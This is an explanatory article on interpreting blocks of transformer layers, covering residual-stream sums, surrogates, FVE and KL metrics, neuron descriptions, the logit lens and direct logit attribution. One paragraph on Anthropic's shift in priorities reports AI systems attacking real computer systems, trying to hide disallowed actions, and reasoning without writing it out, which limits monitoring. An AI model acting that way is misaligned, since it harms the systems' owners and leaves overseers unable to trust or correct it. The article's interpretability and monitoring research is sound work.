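# Explaining what a block of transformer layers does as a whole

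## What is the net function of a block of layers?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. The computation passes through a stack of layers, one after another, and the stack can be deep: GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 96 layers. Interpretability research tries to work out what such a network computes between the text and the prediction. Much of this research examines small parts, such as one neuron or one layer. An alternative is to take several consecutive layers as one unit, a block, and to describe how its output depends on its input. The rule that turns any input into the corresponding output is the block's net function. (Many papers use the word "block" for a single layer, so it pays to check which sense an author intends.)

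### From text to vectors and back

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. It then keeps one vector at each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularized the name "residual stream" for this vector. The paper treats it as a communication channel, from which a layer can read what earlier layers have added but which does no processing of its own. Its width varies from hundreds of numbers per position in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the small model that Hao studies in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, has 24 layers and a stream of 896 numbers.

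A layer consists of an attention step followed by an MLP step. Attention moves information between positions, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how. At a given position, an attention head compares the current vector with the vectors at all positions up to and including this one. It excludes later positions because the model must predict them. The head converts the comparison scores into weights that sum to one, multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Several heads work in parallel, and their outputs add up.

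The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, usually producing a vector several times wider, and applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result. A common choice is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix returns the result to the width of the stream, and the layer adds it to the stream. Without the nonlinear function, the MLP would be equivalent to a single matrix.

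Before each attention or MLP step, modern models also normalize a copy of the stream vector, rescaling it to a standard size. The step works on that copy, so the same write can count for less when the original vector is longer. After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix that turns a stream vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities.

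### The sum of what the layers write

Write h_ℓ for the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ, a_ℓ for what that layer's attention step adds, and m_ℓ for what its MLP adds. Then

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ.

Consider a block that spans layers N+1 to M. Its input is h_N and its output is h_M. Applying the equation once per layer gives

h_M = h_N + (a_(N+1) + m_(N+1)) + … + (a_M + m_M).

At a given position, the block's output h_M is its input h_N plus the sum of everything the layers in between added. The block's net change is therefore Δ = h_M − h_N. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) carries the same expansion back to the embedding.

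This identity follows from the architecture, and it holds in real models up to rounding error. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) checked it in every measurement by comparing the sum of the attention and MLP outputs with the change across the layer. The median relative error was about one part in ten million. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic because subtracting two large, nearly equal vectors magnifies rounding errors. At lower precision, the check fails even though the identity holds.

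Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that both steps of a layer start from the same vector in Pythia, a family of open research models, but this does not affect the sum. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) works with models in which each step learns how strongly to draw on each earlier output, instead of receiving the plain total as in a standard transformer. The equation above does not describe what a layer receives in those models.

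A small example shows what the sum preserves and what it loses. Take a stream with three coordinates and a block of two layers.

| Stage | Vector added | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Input h_N | – | (1, 0, 2) |
| First layer | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 2) |
| Second layer | (−2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |

The net change is Δ = (2, 1, 2) − (1, 0, 2) = (1, 1, 0). The first layer added 3 to the first coordinate and the second layer subtracted 2, so Δ contains only the remaining 1. A block whose first layer wrote (1, 0, 0) and whose second wrote (0, 1, 0) would have the same net change.

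Real models may well contain such erasures. Elhage and colleagues reported hints that some neurons and attention heads do a kind of "memory management": they respond to a direction in the stream and write its negative, which frees the space for other uses. The evidence came from the weights. For example, some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues did not determine whether these neurons and heads always do this or only in some contexts.

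### Why the terms of the sum are not separate effects

Each layer computes its write from a stream that already contains the earlier writes, so removing one layer removes its term from the sum and can also change the terms of later layers.

Suppose the second layer in the example always adds 1 to the second coordinate, and subtracts 2 from the first coordinate whenever that coordinate exceeds 3. With the first layer in place, the first coordinate is 4, so the second layer writes (−2, 1, 0), as in the table. If we delete the first layer, the second layer receives (1, 0, 2). The first coordinate no longer exceeds 3, so the second layer writes (0, 1, 0) and the block outputs (1, 1, 2). Subtracting (3, 0, 0) from the original output would have predicted (−1, 1, 2).

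Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how large this dependence is in trained models. For two layers i and j they compared what layer j writes after layer i has acted with what it writes when layer i is skipped:

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h),

where g stands for everything a layer adds to the stream. In the toy block δ is (−2, 0, 0), and its length is about 0.89 of the length of the second layer's actual write. In seven models with between 410 million and 7 billion parameters, the average ratio for neighbouring layers ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. At the start of training, or at the earliest version available, it had ranged from 0.30 to 0.43. These ratios are not shares of the write. The dependent part can point against the rest, and for groups of six layers, where the same method isolates what appears only when all six act, the average ratio reached 1.40 in one model.

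The dependent part also matters for prediction. Kim and Lim subtracted it from the stream during a normal run and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as a model predicts a text less well. In all 35 combinations of model and group size, this raised perplexity more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. For pairs of layers in Pythia-410M, perplexity rose 11.8-fold, against 3.5-fold for the random vector; in Amber-7B the figures were 2.3 and 1.2. However, skipping a layer gives the next one input that it never receives in ordinary use, so δ partly reflects how layers respond to unfamiliar input. Even so, results this consistent are hard to explain if layers work independently.

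Researchers disagree about how much the additive design helps an interpreter. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream has a "deeply linear structure", which lets them multiply out the weights that connect distant layers. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, questions what the stream is supposed to be linear in. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the stream in the middle of the network, the later state is not the original state plus v or any simple function of v, because every subsequent layer changes what it writes. The note adds that one can express any network, even one without additive connections, as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs by giving the latest layer weight one and the others weight zero. It accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes behaviour as intended, but treats this as an empirical finding that the architecture does not guarantee.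 The note is right about the effects of adding a vector, but the additive design does make each layer's write an exact term in the sum that forms the stream.

Because attention heads draw on earlier positions, a block's output at position t depends on its input at positions 1 to t, not just at t. Two sentences could have identical vectors at position t before a block and different ones after it, because the words before t differ.

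Explaining a block's net change at one position may require looking at what the block does at other positions. One example is induction, a copying mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models without MLPs. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe two steps. First, a head in the first layer writes some information about the previous token at each position, so the position of C carries a trace of B. Then, at the final B, a head in the second layer finds the position with that trace and copies C from it. If the two layers are treated as one block, the sum of their writes at the last position includes the second head's write, which favours C. It does not include the trace of B that made this write possible, because that trace is two positions earlier.

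### One change and the rule behind it

The net change Δ is a vector for one position in one text, while the net function is defined for every input. Two blocks with different net functions can have the same Δ at one input. For example, one block might double a number, x → 2x, and another might add one to it, x → x + 1. At x = 1 both output 2, so both have Δ = 1, but at x = 3 the first outputs 6 and the second outputs 4.

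A description such as "this block adds 1" is therefore correct for the second block at every input, but wrong for the first at almost every input other than x = 1. More observations rule out some possibilities, but infinitely many rules still fit any finite set of points. In a real block the input is thousands of numbers at each of many positions, so any collection of texts samples this space very thinly. In practice, a claim about a net function is a claim about the kind of input that ordinary text produces, and it may fail on other inputs.

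Dunefsky and colleagues draw a closely related distinction for a single MLP, between input-dependent and input-invariant descriptions. Their example concerns features, which are directions in the stream that stand for recognizable concepts. An experiment on one sentence may show that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates another feature after it. The experiment cannot show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the later feature stays off in some other sentence where the Polish feature is active. Averaging over many sentences does not solve the problem, because the average no longer shows how important the connection was in any particular sentence.

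It can also be unclear which input produced a given change. Hao found that several different contexts can produce similar changes across a whole model. The vector may indicate that a noun should come next without specifying which noun. So Δ alone doesn't determine the rule that produced it or the text the rule acted on.

### Terms for judging a description

A surrogate is a simpler function that replaces a block, or some other component, and imitates it. It can be a matrix or a small network. The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues are surrogates for an MLP. They are wide networks in which only a few units are active at a time, and training penalizes the squared distance between their output and the MLP's. A surrogate is a claim about the net function because it predicts an output for every input.

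Ablation means removing a component, or overwriting its output, to see what changes. Even removing a component requires putting something in place of its output. Researchers use zeros, the component's average output, or its output on some other text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that the choice matters a great deal. In one of its tests, a set of 189 attention heads had to do a task alone. They scored +1.26 when the other heads' outputs were replaced with values sampled from other runs, and +1.62 when they were replaced with averages.

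The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, measures how well a method reconstructs a set of vectors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, define it as

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (mean squared distance of the true vectors from their average).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average vector scores 0. Barez and colleagues list 1 − FVE as "unexplained variance".

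The FVE can be negative, and it depends on whether one scores the surrogate on the block's change Δ or its output h_M. Suppose the surrogate for the doubling block is x → x + 1, and we test it at x = 1 and x = 3. The true changes are 1 and 3, and the surrogate predicts 1 and 1. Its mean squared error is 2 and the variance of the changes is 1, so the FVE is −1. The true outputs are 2 and 6, and the surrogate predicts 2 and 4. The error is still 2, but the variance of the outputs is 4, so the FVE is +0.5. The outputs vary more because they still contain the input, which the surrogate is given. An FVE for a block therefore means little unless one knows which of the two vectors it refers to.

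Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the next token. If p is the intact model's distribution and q is the distribution after some replacement, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For example, if the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the replacement changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The order matters, since swapping p and q gives about 0.51.

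FVE and KL divergence can give different results because FVE counts errors in every direction of the residual stream, including directions that don't affect the prediction, while KL divergence measures only how much the prediction changes. A small error in a sensitive direction can change the prediction a lot.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a description or surrogate matches what the block does. The word has a stricter and a looser sense. In the stricter sense, used in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a faithful explanation must track the computation that the model actually uses. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) applies the looser sense to circuits, small sets of components thought to produce a behaviour, and calls a circuit faithful when it performs about as well alone as the full model does. *Rethinking Circuit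 Completeness in Language Models* (2025) measures this partly by KL divergence. For a net function, only the match between input and output matters, so a surrogate may be faithful even if it reaches the right output by steps that no layer in the block takes. An exact sum of writes is not evidence for or against faithfulness, because such a decomposition is what *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* calls "an accounting identity", true whatever the layers compute.

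Completeness is how much of what the block does a description covers. In the two-layer example, "the block adds 1 to the second coordinate" is accurate but incomplete, since the first coordinate also changes. "The block adds (1, 1, 0)" fully describes the net change on that input, but it is a badly incomplete description of the net function because it omits the threshold at 3 that determines what the second layer writes.

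Methods for describing a block differ mainly in which of these things they target. Subtraction yields the net change Δ itself, and multiplying Δ by the unembedding gives a rough list of the tokens it favours. Removing a block, or reordering its layers, tests how much the rest of the model depends on it. Linear surrogates replace the block with one matrix, which researchers either fit to data or compute as an average Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate is nudged. Sparse surrogates extend the transcoder idea to show which features a block reads and which it writes. The newest methods produce descriptions in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one language model, an activation verbalizer, to turn an internal vector into text, and a second, an activation reconstructor, to recover the vector from the text alone. Hao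 applies the same pair to Δ.

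## Why describe a whole block instead of each layer or neuron?

A block's net change is a sum of attention and MLP writes, and each MLP write is in turn a sum over neurons. A neuron is one of the hidden units between the MLP's two matrices. In the gated design that many recent models use, a neuron multiplies the incoming vector by two learned vectors, which gives two numbers, a gate g and a value u. Its activation is σ(g) · u, where σ is a function that stays close to zero when g is strongly negative, so the gate can shut the neuron off. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. With α_i for the activation of neuron i and w_i for its fixed vector, the net change becomes

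Δ = Σ (attention write + Σ_i α_i w_i),

where the outer sum runs over the layers of the block and the inner sum over the neurons in each layer.

To explain a block through its neurons, a researcher has to find out what makes each α_i large, how each w_i affects later computation, and how the neurons affect one another. A block-level description avoids this work by relating h_M directly to h_N. The most obvious reason to avoid it is that a block has so many neurons.

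### How many neurons matter at one token

Most neurons do little at any given moment. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If it started at 2, a 2.9% rise would lower the typical probability of the right token by about 6%.

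A small share of the neurons can still be a very large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep at every token. These are the results for the families without experts:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
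| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold. If the 286,000 neurons needed in the largest model are spread evenly across its layers, a block covering a third of the layers contains about 95,000 of them. According to the reply, Goodfire also left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although ranking them all together would require only 12%.

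A single behaviour needs far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their score m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributes to m, kept the top-ranked neurons, and set all the others to their average activation. They then computed

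faithfulness = (m with only the chosen neurons − m with none) / (m of the full model − m with none),

where "none" means that every neuron has its average value. About 200 neurons brought this close to 1. In the reverse test the researchers averaged out the chosen neurons and left the rest alone, and the same ratio fell close to 0, so little of the behaviour depended on neurons they had missed. (They call this second ratio "completeness", and lower is better, which runs against the ordinary sense of the word.)

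The counts of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because they come from different tests. Arora and colleagues used 200 neurons to preserve one contrast between two words, on sentences built from templates, with the other neurons held at their average values. Preserving nearly all of a model's predictions takes 286,000 neurons when the others are set to zero. Neurons may work well for explaining one behaviour, but a net function covers everything a block does, so the larger count is the relevant one for it.

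Describing each layer as a unit keeps the number of descriptions manageable, since even large models have only dozens of layers. But Kim and Lim's measurements suggest that what a layer writes depends heavily on what the previous layer has just written, so separate descriptions would also have to explain how the layers interact. The descriptions would also include intermediate results that later layers erase.

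### What neighbouring layers have in common

Describing each layer separately is also redundant if neighbouring layers represent the same features. The suspicion that they do is one reason for cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse networks in which a single feature can write to many layers. The evidence that neighbouring layers share features is mixed.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) tracked the directions that represent mathematical concepts through the layers of four models. The cosine between a concept's directions at adjacent layers was 0.88 to 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity faded over about 10 or 11 layers. However, the numbers were the same for the study's control directions, called pseudo-concepts. This is expected in an additive stream, because the vector after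 a layer still contains the vector before it. A direction can therefore persist for many layers even if none of them processes the concept further.

The relations between concepts were much more stable. When the researchers compared the table of similarities between all pairs of concepts at one layer with the same table at another, the agreement was 0.98 to 0.99. Much of the drift was a transformation that all concepts shared. For layers four apart, a linear map fitted on three quarters of the concepts predicted the rest with a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91, while assuming no change gave 0.58 to 0.79. The study used the same texts at every layer, which can inflate both results, but they still suggest that nearby layers represent concepts in closely related ways.

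In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of neurons to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They present this as a reason to study neurons, but it supports describing a whole block at least as much. A block's total effect, h_M − h_N, is the sum of what its layers write to the residual stream, and that sum would be hard to interpret if the same vector meant something different in each layer.

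Facts also tend to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. Switching off one neuron at a time can understate its role, because other components sometimes compensate for the loss (self-repair). If many neurons each push towards the right answer, their combined effect may be easier to interpret than any single neuron's.

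### How automated neuron descriptions work

A model can have a million neurons, so researchers need to automate describing them. In the usual procedure, a program collects passages in which a neuron fires strongly and marks the activation at each token. A language model reads these passages and proposes a short description of what they share. A second model then uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron will fire at each token of new text. The description is scored by how closely these predictions match the real activations.

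Early results for individual neurons were discouraging. According to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Also in 2023, in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

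How well neurons score compared with transcoder features depends on which passages one tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used sorting tests, which measure how easily a judge can tell apart the passages that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

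Such tests also cover only half of a neuron's behaviour. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) distinguishes explanations of which inputs make a neuron fire from explanations of what its firing does to the output. The two can differ greatly. Shone and Dunlap found that one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

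Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates a vector in the residual stream into tokens, to find out what a neuron writes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages Jacobians over many token positions, some of which add enough noise to corrupt the average. The result is a single linear map that approximates later computation, so even a study of individual neurons relies on a rough summary of many layers.

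Goodfire's newer method examines both halves. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these connections into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in several ways:

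- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then supplied activations simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

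These results are much better than those of 2023. The simulation test is the most informative because it measures an effect on the model's predictions. Detection against random text is easier, since even a vague description can rule out an unrelated passage. The simulation figure applies to strong activations. Goodfire concentrates on those because neurons have most of their influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range.

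### The case for neurons

The older objection to describing individual neurons was that many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Cammarata now thinks this explanation was mostly wrong. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated jobs are offshoots of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

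Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes this problem explicit by distinguishing five criteria for saying that a unit has one meaning, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and playing a single causal role. A unit can pass one criterion and fail another. For example, the "John" neuron's inputs look unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases.

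Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't settle how many unrelated situations can make the neuron fire, but it removes much of the worry that what a neuron adds is an arbitrary mixture. Their second article shows that neurons are useful in practice. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

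Some of the learned features meant to replace neurons also appear to be individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 transcoders and looked for features whose input and output directions both closely match those of one neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, such features account for almost none of the feature activations in the early layers, but more than half from the middle of the model onwards. Retraining the transcoder from a different random start produces these features again, while the others vary more.

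The same study compared neurons and transcoders as surrogates. When the researchers kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the surrogate was poor, with an FVE below zero. After they trained one linear map to correct its output, the surrogate's KL divergence from the original model fell below that of the transcoders, but its FVE remained clearly lower than theirs. Apparently much of what transcoders reconstruct has little influence on predictions. However, neurons did badly on narrow concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in close to none.

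testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern about Goodfire's results, which is that they depend on the texts tested. The post asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is a fair request, since unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations is a large part of why people want explanations. Block-level descriptions face the same difficulty, because they too rest on a sample of inputs.

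The neuron studies do, I think it is fair to say, overturn the view that neurons are generally unreadable.

 They are strongest for firm activations in the middle and late layers, and weaker for early layers and narrow concepts.

### From readable neurons to a readable block

Even with an accurate description of every neuron in a block, a reader would still have to combine the descriptions, which do not add up the way vectors do. Suppose two neurons in one layer write (5, 1) and (−5, 1). The total is (0, 2), because the larger components cancel. *RACE* (2026) measures each neuron's contribution by projecting its write onto the direction of the MLP's total write. In this example, each write has a length of about 5.1 but contributes only 1 in that direction. A neuron can therefore fire strongly and have an accurate description, yet contribute little to the net change.

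Tests of individual descriptions do not show how well a large collection of them would work. Goodfire's 73% refers to the damage from removing one neuron. A researcher would have to replace 95,000 neurons with simulated ones to find out whether the errors would partly cancel or grow from layer to layer as each simulated neuron received slightly wrong input.

By contrast, a good description of a whole block can leave out the steps inside it. Arora and colleagues studied prompts that require a model to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, as from Dallas to Texas to Austin. They found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and they could change the answer by changing these neurons' activations. If a block covers the whole process, the description "given a city, this block supplies the capital of its state" could be correct whether the model first works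 out the state or has memorized the capital that goes with each city. Anyone who wants to change the intermediate step, or to predict what happens when it fails, needs to know which it is.

A block may also be harder to interpret than individual neurons in one respect. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. A block's input and output are both residual stream vectors, so if Linsefors is right, block-level methods avoid the large number of neurons but have to work where features overlap most.

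### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued the ambitious goal of decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes models "at different levels of abstraction".

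Some of the reasons are practical. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to this. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

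Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Both teams were judging where their effort would be useful soonest, and neither showed that explanation by parts is impossible. Shone and Dunlap published their defence of neurons on Anthropic's alignment blog ten days before Lindsey's update.

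## What does subtracting a block's input from its output show?

To find out what a block did to one text, a researcher can run the model once, record the block's input h_N and output h_M at one position, and subtract the input from the output to get the net change Δ. This takes little compute and no training, but the result is hard to interpret because it is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers.

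Comparing h_N with h_M directly is less informative, because both vectors contain everything written by the layers before the block. Suppose the stream starts at zero and every layer writes a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The cosine between the stream before the 17th write and the stream after it is 0.97, even though that write is perpendicular to everything already in the stream.

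Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, based a measure on this effect. It compares the streams at all pairs of layers and gives a number of effectively distinct states. If the layers' writes are equally large and unrelated, a model with L layers scores 2L/(L+1), which is less than 2 at any depth. Fifteen of the sixteen models tested scored 20 to 44% below that, largely because real writes resemble one another. A low score therefore does not show that the layers are inactive. Subtracting a block's input from its output removes the stream they share and leaves only the block's writes.

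The same study gives a reason to leave out the first token of a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the norm (length) of the stream at the first position spikes by a factor of 310 at layer 2. If a block includes that layer, an average of Δ over all positions may mostly reflect the spike.

### Reading a vector as tokens

The usual way to read Δ comes from the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies its unembedding only after the last layer, but nostalgebraist also applied it to the normalized stream after earlier layers of GPT-2, which gave a ranking of possible next tokens at each depth. In the 48-layer version, the top tokens often began as nonsense or as words of roughly the right kind. By the middle layers they were usually good guesses, which the later layers refined. One exception came when a text repeated the words "when people say plasma",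 and the second "plasma" reached the top only in the last few layers.

A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not rotate them. Each layer only adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates throughout. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

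The final normalization usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. To read a change instead of a state, one multiplies Δ by these gains and then by the unembedding, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. The block's write promotes the tokens with the largest positive numbers and suppresses those with the most negative. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the difference between two tokens' numbers is more meaningful than either number alone.

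### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Saying that a block "promotes" a token can refer to the unembedding of Δ alone, the difference between the normalized readouts before and after the block, or the model's final prediction. These three measures can give different results even in a very small example.

Suppose a stream has two coordinates and normalization rescales every vector to length 1. The unembedding direction is (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. The block receives h_N = (3, 4), which has length 5, so A scores 3/5 = 0.60 and B scores 4/5 = 0.80. The block then adds Δ = (0, 8). The output (3, 12) has a length of about 12.37, so A now scores 3/12.37 = 0.24 and B scores 12/12.37 = 0.97.

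Δ has no component along A's direction, so its unembedding gives A a zero. A's score fell by 0.36 all the same, because the block made the vector longer and normalization then shrank everything that was already in it. For a token with direction u, the change in score splits exactly into two parts:

u·h_M/|h_M| − u·h_N/|h_N| = u·Δ/|h_M| + u·h_N × (1/|h_M| − 1/|h_N|).

The first part comes from what the block wrote, and the second from rescaling what was already there. For A, the two parts are 0 and −0.36. For B, they are +0.65 and −0.48, a net rise of 0.17.

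The opposite mismatch can also happen. If the block had added (3, 4), doubling its input, the unembedding of Δ would show both tokens as promoted, but neither normalized score would have changed.

The final prediction also depends on the layers after the block. If they add (13, 0), the final stream is (16, 12), which has length 20. A then scores 0.80 and B scores 0.60, even though B was well ahead when the block ended.

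| Quantity | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Unembedding of Δ alone | 0 | 8 |
| Normalized readout before the block | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Normalized readout after the block | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| Difference between the two readouts | −0.36 | +0.17 |
| Final score after the later layers | 0.80 | 0.60 |

### Direct logit attribution for a group of layers

Direct logit attribution puts all writes on a common scale. As *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains, one writes the final stream as a sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output. One then holds the scale of the final normalization at the value it had in that run, and passes each term through the unembedding separately. Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity of Transformer Layers*, express this as

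logits = Σ W(s ⊙ z_i),

where z_i is one component's write, W is the unembedding, s is the fixed scale including the gains, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Because this is a plain sum, one can group the terms freely. The direct contribution of a whole block is W(s ⊙ Δ), which equals the total of its layers' contributions.

In the example, the fixed scale is 1/20. A's final score of 0.80 is the sum of 0.15 from the block's input, 0 from the block, and 0.65 from the later layers. B's final score of 0.60 is the sum of 0.20 from the block's input, 0.40 from the block, and 0 from the later layers.

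*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) instead normalizes each component's output separately. A write of (0, 8) and a write of (0, 0.1) would then both give B a score of 1, and the contributions would no longer add up to the logits. This is fine for seeing which tokens a write favours, but not for measuring how much it contributed.

Fixing the scale also assumes that it would have been the same without the block. If the block had written nothing and the later layers had still added (13, 0), the final stream would have been (16, 4), and A would have scored 0.97 and B 0.24. Compared with that, the block lowered A by 0.17 and raised B by 0.36, whereas the attribution gives 0 and +0.40. In a real model, the later layers would also have written something different. Direct logit attribution therefore divides up the logits of one run exactly, but only roughly estimates the effect of removing the block.

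*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) applies the method to prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. In the late layers, 22 to 27, the contributions to the forbidden word's logit were:

| Outcome | MLPs | Attention | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model avoided the word | +9.7 | −1.2 | +8.5 |
| The model used the word | +12.4 | −0.8 | +11.6 |

Treating these layers as one block gives only the last column, which shows that they pushed towards the forbidden word in both cases, and more strongly when the model failed. The column does not show that attention pushed the other way, or that the MLPs account for 2.7 of the 3.1 logits separating the two outcomes.

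Large direct contributions sometimes identify components that matter. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for attention heads that find an answer in a long text that does not state it word for word. They scored each head by how much more it contributed to the correct token from the relevant passage than from the rest of the text. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads cut a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402.

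The researchers then disabled the lowest-scoring heads, which also contributed strongly to the correct token, but mainly from irrelevant parts of the text. Answer quality hardly changed. A block could likewise make a large direct contribution to the right answer without being necessary for it.

### When a later layer erases the write

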